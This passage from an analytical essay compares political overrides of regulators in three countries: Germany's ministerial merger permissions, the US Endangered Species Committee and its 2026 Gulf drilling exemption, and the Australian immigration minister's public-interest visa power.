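| VEBA/Gelsenberg | 1974 | Long-term oil supply; German interests in the world oil market |
| Thyssen/Hüller | 1977 | Preserving technical know-how |
| VEBA/BP | 1979 | Energy supply; restructuring the oil industry without state intervention |
| IBH/Wibau | 1981 | Access to foreign markets |
| Daimler-Benz/MBB | 1989 | International competitiveness; the prospect of lower subsidies |
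| E.ON/Ruhrgas | 2002 | Energy supply; Ruhrgas's competitiveness abroad |
| Greifswald University Hospital/Wolgast hospital | 2008 | Medical research |
| Edeka/Kaiser's Tengelmann | 2016 | Jobs; collective agreements and workers' rights |
| Miba/Zollern | 2019 | Know-how for the energy transition |

The grounds ministers have accepted have clearly widened, from the oil supply of an entire country to employees' rights at one supermarket chain. It is less clear that ministers went beyond the act's founding purpose, because the act, unlike Britain's system, has no closed list of public interests, and ministers are free to recognise new ones. Some of the later grounds had also been raised before. The companies in VEBA/BP claimed in 1979 that their deal would save jobs, but the minister did not examine the claim because energy supply was reason enough.

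Ministers did not automatically accept a ground that had succeeded before. In Miba/Zollern, three years after saving jobs was accepted as a ground in Edeka/Tengelmann, the companies argued that their merger would also save jobs. The minister, Peter Altmaier, rejected the argument because they had not shown that Zollern's bearings business would close without the merger, according to *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern*, the federal government's 2019 reply to questions from members of parliament.

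Altmaier permitted the joint venture anyway, arguing that combining the two companies' know-how would help the energy transition. When asked, the government could not say what share of their bearings went into renewable energy, because some of the relevant products did not exist yet. Altmaier required the companies to invest €50 million in the venture within five years. The Monopolies Commission had opposed the merger and considered an investment duty too vague and too close to supervising the companies' conduct, which is forbidden. By 2023, Budzinski and Stöhr were noting growing doubts in the press about whether the promised benefits would appear.

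### E.ON and Ruhrgas

The energy company E.ON was formed by a merger involving VEBA, which had already benefited from the first and third permissions in the table. The override's first use, in 1974, served a business interest of the state because the federal government was an owner of the companies involved. The minister granted permission without waiting for an opinion from the Monopolies Commission, which later wrote one on its own initiative and opposed the merger.

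In 2002 E.ON wanted a majority of the votes in Ruhrgas, Germany's largest natural gas importer. Many of E.ON's regional distributors bought their gas from Ruhrgas. The Cartel Office concluded that the takeover would tie these distributors to Ruhrgas and remove Ruhrgas as a potential competitor in their areas. It also expected E.ON and its rival RWE to strengthen their joint dominance in selling electricity to large customers.

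E.ON argued that the merger would secure Germany's energy supply, and pointed out that ministers had accepted this justification before. Those precedents were weaker than they looked, because the ministry had concluded in a review published in 1992 that supply security had turned out to matter very little in the earlier cases.

The Monopolies Commission found no sign of any danger to Germany's gas supply. It accepted none of the five public benefits that E.ON claimed, and thought the country needed more varied sources of gas. Two prominent economists, Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Hans-Werner Sinn, disagreed in reports that E.ON had commissioned. Weizsäcker thought the merger would make it possible to finance pipelines and work more closely with Russia. Sinn thought a powerful national company could bargain better with exporting countries and would be easier for the government to control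 in a crisis. One member of the commission, Winfried Haastert, also dissented in E.ON's favour.

The ministry granted permission on conditions that included selling some holdings and releasing gas to competitors. It defined secure supply to include reasonable prices as well as sufficient quantities, and held that Germany had a "vital interest" in a functioning Russian gas industry. "Energy supply" had also been the ground for permission in 1974, but it now covered investment in another country's gas fields.

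The economics minister, Werner Müller, declared a possible conflict of interest. He had held a senior position at VEBA, had worked in the energy industry for 25 years and was drawing a pension from the E.ON group. His state secretary, Alfred Tacke, made the decision in his place, but Müller was still Tacke's superior.

Müller returned to the energy industry in 2003. A year later Tacke joined an E.ON affiliate whose supervisory board Müller now chaired. Opposition politicians called it corruption and cronyism. These jobs do not prove that anyone traded the permission for a job, and the government had its own reasons for wanting a partnership with Russia. But as Budzinski and Stöhr point out, nobody in the procedure discussed whether that partnership was in the public interest. They suggest that a company that owes its market power to the government may be easier for it to steer.

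The Düsseldorf court suspended the permission because of serious procedural errors. The ministry then held another hearing and slightly changed the conditions, the challengers settled out of court, and the permission stood with the same justification. The government's OECD paper says judicial review led to the annulment of one permission. If this is the case it refers to, "annulment" is misleading, because the merger went ahead.

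In hindsight, Budzinski and Stöhr regard the permission as a mistake. Russia's share of Germany's gas imports rose from about 40% in 2000 to 55% in 2020, and most of those deliveries stopped after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The case against the minister's forecast is strong, but the evidence that the merger caused the dependence is weaker, because the share was already rising before 2002 and competing importers might also have bought cheap Russian gas.

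### Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann

In April 2015 the Cartel Office prohibited Edeka, Germany's largest food retailer, from buying the supermarket chain Kaiser's Tengelmann. Both companies applied for ministerial permission the same month. The Monopolies Commission advised against it, but in March 2016 the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, approved the takeover. He took almost eleven months to decide, although the act provided for four.

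Gabriel said he granted permission to save jobs and to preserve workers' rights under collective agreements and co-determination, the German system of employee representation. He attached conditions, some of which the companies had to meet before completing the deal. The chair of the Monopolies Commission, law professor Daniel Zimmer, resigned in protest.

Rival retailers, including Rewe, challenged the permission, and the Düsseldorf court suspended it in July 2016. The judges saw grounds to suspect Gabriel of bias because he had held confidential talks with the heads of Edeka and Tengelmann during the procedure. Gabriel denied favouritism. The judges also found, provisionally, that preserving collective agreements was not a public interest that could justify the merger, and that he had failed to consider possible job losses elsewhere in the Edeka group. Because these criticisms went beyond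 procedural errors, they suggest that courts can set some limits on an open standard even when the law requires them to leave economic judgements alone.

However, the court never gave a final ruling on the permission. Edeka reached agreements with its challengers, and Rewe withdrew in December 2016 in return for some of the Kaiser's Tengelmann stores. The takeover then went ahead.

The companies continued their separate appeal against the original prohibition, partly because they were considering a claim for damages, but lost in August 2017. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court confirms prohibition of EDEKA/Kaiser's Tengelmann merger* (2017), the court held that the merger would have created a dominant position at least in Berlin, which was enough to justify the prohibition.

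Both E.ON/Ruhrgas and Edeka/Tengelmann went ahead after a suspension because the companies settled with the challengers. Competitors have the money and motive to bring such cases, but a share of the business can be enough to make them settle. Customers who face higher prices get nothing from the settlement.

Parliament reformed the procedure in 2017. The minister now has to give specific reasons for departing from the Monopolies Commission's opinion. If the decision takes longer than four months, the ministry has to explain the delay to parliament, and an application normally counts as refused after six months. But the reform also made permissions harder to challenge in court. A third party now has to claim that the permission violates its own rights, whereas previously a competitor could seek a suspension without doing so.

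### The hospital mergers

In July 2024 the Cartel Office prohibited Heidelberg University Hospital from taking a majority stake in Mannheim University Hospital. The hospitals appealed and publicly considered asking for ministerial permission. Parliament changed the law for the whole hospital sector before the end of the year.

Until the end of 2030, a hospital merger can avoid the Cartel Office's review if the state authority responsible for hospital planning confirms that the merger is necessary to improve care and that no other competition rules prevent it. SZA notes that the Cartel Office had reviewed more than 400 hospital mergers since 2003 and prohibited only eight. The exemption lets mergers across an entire sector bypass this review without requiring the minister to weigh each one publicly.

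The Heidelberg case also raised a possible conflict of interest. The state of Baden-Württemberg owns the Heidelberg hospital, as the Bundeskartellamt (2024) noted when it announced the prohibition. In January 2025, the state's health-industry portal, Gesundheitsindustrie BW, reported that the state's social affairs ministry would decide on the clearance after consulting the Bundeskartellamt. By December the hospitals had signed contracts giving Heidelberg almost 90% of the Mannheim hospital, according to Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg (2025).

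In its comments on the activity report of the Bundeskartellamt (2025), the federal government rejected the concern that the exemption would reduce patients' choice and weaken competition on quality. It argued that larger, more specialised hospitals would treat patients better, and that planning authorities were well placed to judge this. That may be right, and the exemption is at least set to expire, but it does not appear in a count of ministerial permissions.

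### Does the override protect the Cartel Office?

In its OECD paper, the German government defends the ministerial permission partly by arguing that a separate political stage directs pressure at the ministry and lets the Cartel Office concentrate on competition. Such a stage is meant to divert the kind of pressure McNollgast describes in the case of the space shuttle, where Congress pushed NASA for an early first launch despite technical misgivings.

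There is some evidence that the override protects the Cartel Office from political pressure. In 1974 the office prohibited VEBA/Gelsenberg even though the federal government was an owner, which Budzinski and Stöhr say made no difference to its analysis. In the supermarket case, the political fight was about Gabriel, and the Cartel Office's findings were upheld in court. It is impossible to know whether the office would have given way without the override. The protection is also limited, because politicians who cannot change the Cartel Office's conclusions can still take cases away from it, as they did with the hospital exemption.

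Budzinski and Stöhr accept that a democracy may knowingly give up some competition for another goal, but they object to economic benefits as a reason for doing so. Competition generally supports growth and employment and holds down prices, so a merger that damages it is unlikely to serve those goals. If a merger makes companies more efficient, the Cartel Office can consider this in its own review, and the courts can correct the Office if it fails to.

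They would therefore delete economy-wide advantages and international competitiveness from section 42, leaving only the overriding public interest. The companies would have to prove four things:

1. The merger serves a goal that is demonstrably of overriding public interest.
2. Effective competition prevents or hinders that goal.
3. Market power would achieve it better.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost of weaker competition, and no less harmful measure would work as well.

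Budzinski and Stöhr proposed that the Monopolies Commission's opinion should stand unless the companies disproved it, and that a court should take the final decision instead of the minister. They considered giving that decision to parliament, but feared that permissions would become part of political bargaining. Their proposal would formally keep the override, but few of the mergers in the table would be likely to pass.

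As part of their argument, Budzinski and Stöhr report in *Der Ministererlaubnis-Fall Miba/Zollern* that most of the public benefits claimed in the 22 earlier cases either never appeared or did not depend on the merger. However, ministers had permitted only nine of those mergers, so the sample for judging what permissions achieve is very small.

Their proposal would preserve most of the Cartel Office's protection, because the office would still decide on competition alone and companies could still take other arguments elsewhere. The government's argument supports having a second stage, but not having a politician run it.

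The better argument for a minister is accountability. Someone has to decide how large a price rise a given number of jobs is worth, and voters can remove a politician, but not a judge, whose answer they dislike. German law stops courts from reviewing the minister's economic judgement for much the same reason. The argument is strongest when any harm from a permission appears quickly. Müller and Tacke had both left government by 2004, nearly two decades before Germany's reliance on Russian gas became a crisis.

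## The US Endangered Species Committee

Germany's minister decides alone, but the US Congress gave a comparable power, created in 1978, to a committee of senior officials and required applicants to go through a long public procedure first. The same section of the law included a shortcut for national security, which nobody used until March 2026.

### From an absolute ban to an exception

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects animals and plants that the government has listed as endangered or threatened. Under section 7, a federal agency must ensure that nothing it carries out, funds or authorises is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or damage its critical habitat. The rule also applies to many private projects, because they need federal permits.

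An agency whose project may harm a listed species consults the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service issues a "biological opinion". If it expects the project to jeopardise a species, it must identify any "reasonable and prudent alternative", meaning a feasible way to achieve the project's purpose without doing so. If there is none, the opinion works as a veto.

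At first nobody could set that veto aside. The act prohibited jeopardy "without exception", according to Mondaq's *Invoking The "God Squad" In A National Energy Emergency*. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, was building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River, and the Fish and Wildlife Service had determined that the dam would jeopardise the snail darter, a small fish. The court stopped construction even though the dam was nearly finished. The judges did not weigh the dam's value against the fish's, because they thought Congress had already decided in favour of the fish.

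Congress amended the act the same year to create the Endangered Species Committee, which environmentalists call the "God Squad". A Senate report from the time, quoted in the Justice Department's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2026), described conflicts between protecting species and "other legitimate national goals and priorities" such as energy and economic development. Pat Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the provision, said the Committee could grant an exemption that leads to a species' extinction (Nilsen, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, 2026).

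### The ordinary route

According to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), the federal agency, the governor of the state or a company seeking a federal permit can apply for an exemption once a service has found that the project would violate section 7. The secretary of the interior or of commerce, depending on the species, then has 20 days to check that the applicant consulted the service in good faith, completed any required biological assessment and did not commit resources in a way that ruled out alternatives.

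If the application passes, an administrative law judge holds a public hearing, and the secretary reports to the Committee on the alternatives, the importance of the project and ways to limit the damage. The secretary of state can end the process by certifying that an exemption would break a treaty.

Under section 7(h), the Committee must then find that:

1. No reasonable and prudent alternative exists.
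2. The project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species.
3. The project has regional or national significance.
4. Neither the agency nor the permit applicant made a forbidden commitment of resources.

"Public interest" is as open-ended a standard here as in Germany, but it is only half of one of the four tests. The Committee must also order measures to reduce the harm to the species.

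The Committee has seven votes. Six belong to the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The affected states share the seventh. An exemption needs five votes, cast in person, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

The president controls the committee because he appoints the six officials and can dismiss them. He also appoints the state representatives, on the recommendation of their governors. The five-vote requirement is therefore a fairly weak check on a determined president. The hearing and the report may constrain him more, because they put the evidence on record before the vote.

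### Two dams and an owl

Congress reversed the usual default for the Tellico Dam. As Kranz (2026) explains in *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, the dam would automatically get its exemption if the Committee failed to finish its work by a set date. The Committee met the deadline and unanimously refused the exemption in early 1979. It also unanimously approved an exemption for the Grayrocks Dam, which the Fish and Wildlife Service had expected to jeopardise the whooping crane.

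Later that year, Congress exempted Tellico anyway, in a spending law that President Jimmy Carter signed. Like Germany's hospital exemption, this exemption does not appear in a count of overrides.

Three more applicants started the process between 1979 and 1986 but withdrew. The Committee's next decision concerned logging in Oregon, where the Fish and Wildlife Service had found that 52 timber sales planned by the Bureau of Land Management would jeopardise the northern spotted owl. The bureau requested exemptions for 44 of them. The interior secretary judged 31 unsuitable, and in 1992 the Committee exempted the remaining 13 by a split vote.

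Environmental groups challenged the decision in court, alleging that the White House had privately contacted individual members. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the usual ban on off-the-record contacts with decision-makers applied to the Committee. The judges reasoned that the public's right to attend meetings and read the records would mean little if members could decide based on private conversations. They ordered a hearing to establish who had said what to whom.

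The Bureau of Land Management then dropped the timber sales, so the court never ruled on the exemption itself. By then, the Committee had decided three cases and granted two exemptions, of which only the one for Grayrocks survived. The Committee did not meet again for more than 30 years.

### The national-security shortcut

Under section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act, the Committee must exempt any federal project if the defence secretary finds that an exemption is "necessary for reasons of national security". The act does not define national security or specify what the finding must contain. National security is also a ground for government control of AI models.

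A much narrower provision of section 7 lets the president, after declaring a major disaster, exempt the repair or replacement of public facilities in the area. He must determine that the work is necessary to prevent a recurrence and reduce the potential loss of life, and that the emergency leaves no time for the ordinary procedure. Congress put no comparable limits on the defence secretary.

| | Ordinary route | National-security route, as the government used it in 2026 |
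|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An agency, a governor or a permit applicant | The defence secretary |
| Steps before the vote | Application, public hearing and report | A written finding |
| What the Committee decides | Whether the project passes the four tests | Nothing; it must grant the exemption |
| Measures to reduce harm | The Committee must order them | The Committee need not order any |
| Time taken | More than seven months in 1991–92 | 18 days |

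### The Gulf exemption

President Donald Trump first tried to use the Committee's ordinary exemption process. In January 2025, he declared an energy emergency and ordered the Committee to meet at least four times a year. In March, he told it to give timber projects similar treatment. The Committee did not meet because it had no applications to consider. In August, an order on the commercial space industry raised the possibility of using the national-security exemption instead.

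Oil and gas companies in the Gulf of Mexico, which the administration calls the Gulf of America, were meanwhile operating under a May 2025 biological opinion from the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service had concluded that the federal drilling programme would probably jeopardise the Rice's whale, a species with about 50 members left that lives only in the Gulf, because ships might hit the animals. It also identified an alternative that would allow drilling to continue, using technology to avoid collisions.

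Environmental groups sued in Maryland, arguing that the opinion underestimated the danger to wildlife. The state and industry groups sued in Louisiana, arguing that the opinion exaggerated the danger. On 23 January 2026, the Louisiana court ruled that parts of the opinion protected the whale too much. It sent the opinion back for revision but left it in force.

Three days later, the Interior Department, which regulates drilling in the Gulf, contacted the Defense Department about the lawsuits. On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the finding, released by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for his department. He reasoned as follows:

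- The Gulf supplies about two million barrels of oil a day, or 15% of US crude production.
- The biological opinions protect regulators and companies from liability when their work harms listed species.
- If a court struck an opinion down, regulators would have to halt approvals or review some 6,000 applications a year one by one.
- A halt would disrupt military fuel supplies, raise petrol prices and bring more oil revenue to Russia and Iran.
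- Even without such a ruling, the lawsuits were taking up officials' time and starting to discourage investment.

Hegseth had a precedent for the third point. In 2024 the Maryland court struck down the previous opinion, and drilling continued only because the judge delayed the ruling's effect until the service could write a new opinion. The judge, however, took care to avoid a shutdown even after finding the opinion unlawful.

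Some of the uncertainty he complained of came from lawsuits by supporters of drilling. Louisiana, which won in January, had also persuaded a court in 2023 to strike down earlier protections for the whale. Exempting the whole programme from the act dealt with suits from both sides, but only the environmental groups were asking for more protection.

Hegseth acknowledged that drilling was not about to stop. In a passage quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, he wrote that the government had to "eliminate the threat of vacatur, rather than waiting to see if it materializes". (Vacatur is a court's annulment of an official decision.)

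The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked a court in Washington to postpone the Committee's meeting. The judge refused on 27 March, according to WTOP News' *Judge won't block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026). Four days later, the Committee met for about 15 minutes. The United States was at war with Iran, which had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and energy prices were rising sharply. The members read prepared statements on a livestream, and most took the view that Hegseth's finding left them no discretion. They voted unanimously for the exemption.

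The chair, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, headed the department that had raised the matter and oversees the drilling. Only the six federal officials signed the order, with no representative of any Gulf state, but it needed just five votes.

The exemption covers all oil and gas exploration, development and production under the federal offshore programme in the Gulf, for as long as those activities last. The 2025 opinion covered 95 million acres. Agencies no longer have to consult the services about this work or avoid jeopardising a species, and the act's ban on killing or harming listed animals no longer applies to it. Stevenson and DiGiacomo-Rapp (2026), in *Trump Cabinet exempts Gulf drilling from species protections*, called this the broadest exemption in the law's history. In *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, the environmental law group Earthjustice counted at least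 20 endangered or threatened species that the exemption could affect.

The order requires agencies to continue the protective measures already in the drilling programme, but the Harvard programme questioned how anyone could enforce them under the act once the activities were exempt. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond pointed out in *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* that operators might now ask agencies to reconsider wildlife conditions in their existing permits.

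### Did the Committee have a choice?

The government's argument rests on the wording of section 7(j), under which the Committee "shall" grant the exemption "notwithstanding any other provision" of the act. In its order, printed in the Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the Committee concluded that "any other provision" includes the application, the four tests and the duty to order protective measures. The Congressional Research Service partly anticipated this reading in 2017, when it described the vote as a formality whose outcome the defence secretary's finding would determine.

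The challengers mostly dispute what must happen before the Committee votes. They argue that the Committee may act only after a service has found that a project would jeopardise a species and that no alternative exists. In the Gulf, the service had found an alternative. They also argue that the law allows exemptions for a particular "agency action", not for every future drilling project in the region.

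The government seems to have the better argument about the Committee's discretion, since "shall" is hard to read as leaving members free to refuse. But even if they must grant the exemption, that leaves open how much procedure must come first. Kranz suggests that the ordinary process might still apply, with only the outcome guaranteed. A hearing would then seem rather pointless, although it would at least create a public record of the danger to the whale and the alternatives to an exemption.

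Hegseth's finding is easier to attack. Earthjustice said in *'Extinction Committee' Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that the act had not caused regulators to deny a single permit or reject a development plan in the Gulf. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) objects that Hegseth's idea of national security would cover virtually anything that affects the economy. It adds that he did not consult the State Department, the National Security Council or the CIA about the geopolitical effects he described.

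Hegseth can reply that Congress connected offshore oil to security. The law on offshore drilling lists national security among the reasons for developing these resources, and some military bases get their fuel directly from Gulf refineries. These facts make oil production a plausible security concern, but they do not show that exempting the whole industry was *necessary* while the companies were still allowed to drill.

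### The lawsuits

The courts have not yet ruled on whether the finding was justified. Under section 7(n), anyone challenging an exemption under section 7(h) must file in a federal appeals court within 90 days. The environmental groups argued that the Gulf exemption came from section 7(j) and that they could therefore sue in a district court instead. The Justice Department replied that section 7(h) is the only source of exemptions and that Hegseth's finding was just a preliminary step.

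The government thus treats the Gulf exemption as a 7(h) exemption when deciding where opponents can sue, but not which tests the exemption must pass. The two positions are awkward together but consistent, because section 7(j) could remove the tests without creating a separate kind of exemption.

The district court in Washington accepted the argument about jurisdiction. RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that the court dismissed three suits on 16, 20 and 23 November 2026. The first dismissal covered the claims against Hegseth's finding.

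The exemption had already ended the Maryland lawsuit that Hegseth described as a threat. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision*, the court dismissed it in June because the exemption had left nothing to decide. The court therefore did not rule on whether the 2025 opinion protected wildlife adequately.

An appeal against the exemption is still pending in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana and Texas. The environmental groups have withdrawn their petitions there, leaving only oil and gas interests as petitioners. The court will consider whether the Committee can attach protective measures to an exemption. Oral argument is scheduled for 6 January 2027, according to the law firm Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026).

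The environmental groups have 60 days to appeal the November dismissals. If they lose, Hegseth's finding may never get a full review, because the 90-day limit for new petitions passed around the start of July. The exemption remains in force. Nossaman's 1 December update mentions no further exemptions.

### Restraint, drift or an old power?

The ordinary procedure may explain the Committee's three quiet decades. The best evidence is from 2025, when President Trump wanted regular meetings and did not get them. He controlled the federal agencies that could have applied, but an application needs a project that a service has found to violate section 7, and ordering the Committee to meet did not produce such a project.

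The Congressional Research Service explains this more simply by saying that the Committee rarely had anything to override. Most projects don't need formal consultation, and when one does, the services usually find no jeopardy or suggest a workable alternative. When the services did block a large group of projects, in the owl case, the Bureau of Land Management asked the Committee to exempt about 85% of them. The services may be good at redesigning projects, or they may avoid vetoes that would bring them political trouble, and the number of exemptions doesn't show which.

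No defence secretary used the national-security route for 47 years, even though it required no application, hearing or report. This also counts against the idea that procedure kept the power in check. Defence secretaries may have had no use for the route, or they may have expected the political damage to outweigh the benefit. The war and the rise in energy prices probably changed that calculation in 2026, and the administration had already shown that it was willing to use emergency powers for energy projects.

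The case against calling this drift is fairly strong. Congress did not define national security in section 7(j), the wording did not change, and the Senate report had mentioned energy as one of the goals that conflicted with protecting species. Section 7(j) was used only once, after 47 years, so there is no trend in frequency and no earlier practice to drift from.

The Gulf exemption did, however, depart from the Committee's earlier practice. In its first three cases, a service had blocked particular projects, and the Committee weighed their value against the danger to a species. In 2026 the service had allowed drilling to continue with an alternative, and the exemption protected an entire industry from possible court rulings. Both the subjects and the function of exemptions had drifted, even if Congress made this possible from the start.

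Using section 7(j) probably changed the outcome as well as saving time. Under the ordinary process, the existence of a reasonable and prudent alternative would have counted against the drilling programme on the first test. The members would also have had to defend their votes on the evidence, whereas under section 7(j) they could point to Hegseth's finding.

Future use of section 7(j) would help show whether the Gulf exemption was a wartime exception. If the government invoked the provision for commercial spaceports, as the August 2025 order suggested it might, without a comparable emergency, administrations would seem to have little reason to choose the ordinary route again. If the provision instead went unused through later disputes over energy and wildlife, the war would look like the better explanation for the Gulf exemption.

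## The Australian immigration minister's public-interest power

The US Endangered Species Committee granted three exemptions in its first 48 years, while Australia's immigration minister intervened 483 times in the financial year 2002–03 alone, on behalf of people whom a tribunal had refused a visa. A minister needs staff to handle that many cases, and in 2023 the High Court of Australia held that the staff had taken over a judgement that belonged to the minister.

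### What the minister can do

The power is what remains of the wide discretion that the migration acts of 1901 and 1958 gave the minister. According to the policy brief *Ministerial discretion in migration matters*, reforms in 1989 replaced most of that discretion with binding rules for each category of visa, but still let the minister grant visas in individual cases.

Section 351 of the Migration Act originally applied to tribunal decisions on ordinary visas, such as partner and work visas. Section 417 gave the minister the same power over refugee cases. Parliament repealed section 417 in October 2024, and section 351 now covers both. Section 501J gives the minister a similar power over refusals on character grounds.

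Under section 351, a minister who "thinks that it is in the public interest" may replace the tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant, and may even grant a visa that the tribunal had no power to grant. The minister cannot use the section to make an applicant's position worse, so applicants have little reason not to ask. A grant is unlikely to provoke a lawsuit, whereas in Germany rival companies have gone to court over ministerial permissions.

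The power is personal, so no official can exercise it on the minister's behalf, although an assistant minister in the same portfolio can. The High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023) explains that the power involves two decisions, first whether to consider a case and then whether a better outcome for the applicant is in the public interest. The minister has no duty to make either decision and cannot be compelled to. WLSQ's *Ministerial Intervention* (2026), a community legal centre's factsheet, warns applicants that the minister need not give reasons for refusing and that they cannot appeal a refusal.

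A minister who intervenes must give both houses of parliament a statement setting out the tribunal's decision, the new decision and the minister's reasons for thinking it is in the public interest. Parliament gets no such statement about requests that the minister turns down or never sees.

### Requests, refusals and interventions

The best early figures come from the Senate Select Committee on Ministerial Discretion in Migration Matters' *Report* (2004). The table follows one of its chapters, the Parliament of Australia's *Patterns of use of ministerial discretion*. A "refusal" here is a tribunal decision that upheld the department's refusal, so the minister could have intervened in each case.

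| Financial year (July–June) | Refusals | Interventions | Share of refusals | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 582 | 17 | 2.9% | Hand |
| 1992–93 | 808 | 71 | 8.8% | Hand (64), Bolkus (7) |
| 1993–94 | 2,268 | 98 | 4.3% | Bolkus |
| 1994–95 | 3,096 | 130 | 4.2% | Bolkus |
| 1995–96 | 3,634 | 77 | 2.1% | Bolkus (76), Ruddock (1) |
| 1996–97 | 5,116 | 88 | 1.7% | Ruddock |
| 1997–98 | 6,766 | 90 | 1.3% | Ruddock |
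| 1998–99 | 7,084 | 229 | 3.2% | Ruddock |
| 1999–2000 | 7,042 | 265 | 3.8% | Ruddock |
| 2000–01 | 7,356 | 398 | 5.4% | Ruddock |
| 2001–02 | 8,007 | 362 | 4.5% | Ruddock |
| 2002–03 | 8,946 | 483 | 5.4% | Ruddock |

Philip Ruddock intervened 1,916 times in these years, compared with 311 for Nick Bolkus and 81 for Gerry Hand. But he also had far more refusals to consider. Over his seven full years as minister, he intervened in 3.8% of them, slightly more than the 3.4% in the previous three years, when Bolkus made nearly all the decisions.

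How much of the growth came from demand depends on the starting year. Between 1996–97 and 2002–03, refusals rose by 75% while the share that Ruddock overrode tripled. If the share had stayed at 1.7%, he would have intervened about 154 times in 2002–03 instead of 483. However, 1996–97 was close to the bottom of a dip. Between 1993–94 and 2002–03, refusals almost quadrupled while the share rose by only a quarter, so an unchanged share would have produced about 387 interventions. The longer comparison seems fairer, and it points to caseload as the main cause.

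Requests grew faster than refusals, from 814 in 1996–97 to nearly 6,000 in 2002–03, so the rate of intervention per request fell from 10.8% to 8.1%. The immigration department told the committee not to rely on this measure, because a few well-publicised cases can attract many requests each. It had also taken the request figures from databases built for other purposes, such as tracking the minister's mail.

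The department also attributed the growth to a change in how ministers dealt with large groups. Earlier ministers had created special visa categories for them. Hand's covered about 6,900 people in 1990, and Bolkus's more than 42,700 in 1993, mainly from China, the former Yugoslavia and Sri Lanka. Ruddock created one for 7,200 people in 1997 and then stopped. About 1,700 East Timorese who had spent years on protection visas, for example, got no category of their own. Ministers were now using the override for some of the cases they had previously handled by changing the rules.

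Ruddock left the portfolio on 6 October 2003. In his last 14 weeks he intervened 597 times, more than in the whole previous financial year, including in 138 refugee cases that he decided in his final six days. He may have been finishing pending cases, but an outgoing minister also has less reason to worry about what later applicants will expect.

Later figures count people instead of cases, and one case can cover a family. They come from answers to senators' questions: the Department of Immigration and Border Protection's *Ministerial intervention requests* (2017) and, from 2017–18, the Department of Home Affairs' *Ministerial interventions made by Ministers* (2022) and *Ministerial intervention requests* (2022).

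| Financial year | People requesting | People whom ministers helped | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 5,164 | 951 | 18% |
| 2013–14 | 6,502 | 415 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 5,059 | 386 | 8% |
| 2015–16 | 4,258 | 695 | 16% |
| 2016–17 (ten months) | 2,494 | 690 | 28% |
| 2017–18 | 1,846 | 413 | 22% |
| 2018–19 | 1,364 | 96 | 7% |
| 2019–20 | 1,447 | 121 | 8% |
| 2020–21 | 1,584 | 79 | 5% |
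| 2021–22 (six months) | 850 | 37 | 4% |

Between 2012–13 and 2020–21, requests fell by about 70% and successful ones by more than 90%. The 79 people helped in 2020–21 belonged to 43 cases, fewer than a tenth of Ruddock's total in 2002–03. This decline is not what we would expect if each unpunished use of an override made the next one easier. The department keeps no breakdown by minister, so it is hard to say who was responsible for the fall. In 2017 it told a senator that compiling even a split between the minister and the assistant minister would be an "inappropriate diversion of resources".

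The decline may also overstate the minister's restraint. Section 195A gives the minister a separate power, also personal and non-compellable, to grant a visa to someone who is in Australia unlawfully. Ministers used it in 478 cases in 2020–21. The same politician is again choosing individuals by the same kind of open standard, although this power does not override a tribunal because it does not depend on a tribunal's refusal.

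### How officials came to do the sorting

A minister who personally read 6,000 requests a year would have to read more than 20 every working day. In the Parliament of Australia's *The role of the minister*, the Senate committee asked whether a migration system should include so many personal decisions at all.

In practice, officials read the requests first. Ministers issued guidelines describing the "unique or exceptional circumstances" that might persuade them to intervene. In Ruddock's time, officials wrote full submissions on promising cases and listed the others in a schedule. He could still pick cases from the schedule, and in the three years to June 2003 he asked for full submissions on 105 of them. Even if all 105 had succeeded, they would have made up only about 8% of his interventions in that period. Officials seem to have settled most of the other cases when they first sorted the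 requests.

Under guidelines from 2009, the minister still received a short summary of even the weakest first requests. New instructions removed that step in March 2016. Officials were to "finalise" a case without referring it if they thought it lacked unique or exceptional circumstances. They could refer a repeat request only if they also found a significant change in circumstances that raised new issues.

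It is unclear how many more people this kept from the minister. The number of people officials referred equalled about 55% of the number who made requests in both 2013–14 and 2014–15, under the older guidelines, then 81% in 2015–16 and 58% in the following ten months. The Department of Home Affairs' *Ministerial interventions* (2022) reports that 2,065 people were waiting for an answer at the end of 2021.

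### Access and lobbying

Allegations in parliament about Ruddock's use of the power, including that he had favoured certain nationalities, led the Senate to set up its inquiry in June 2003. Of the 2,446 people who received visas through ministerial intervention between 1997–98 and 2002–03, 213 were from Fiji and 200 from Lebanon, the two largest groups. Afghanistan and Iraq, the main source countries for protection visas, were not among the top ten. This could be because people who win protection from the department or a tribunal do not need the minister to intervene. Detecting favouritism would require comparing people of different nationalities with similar claims.

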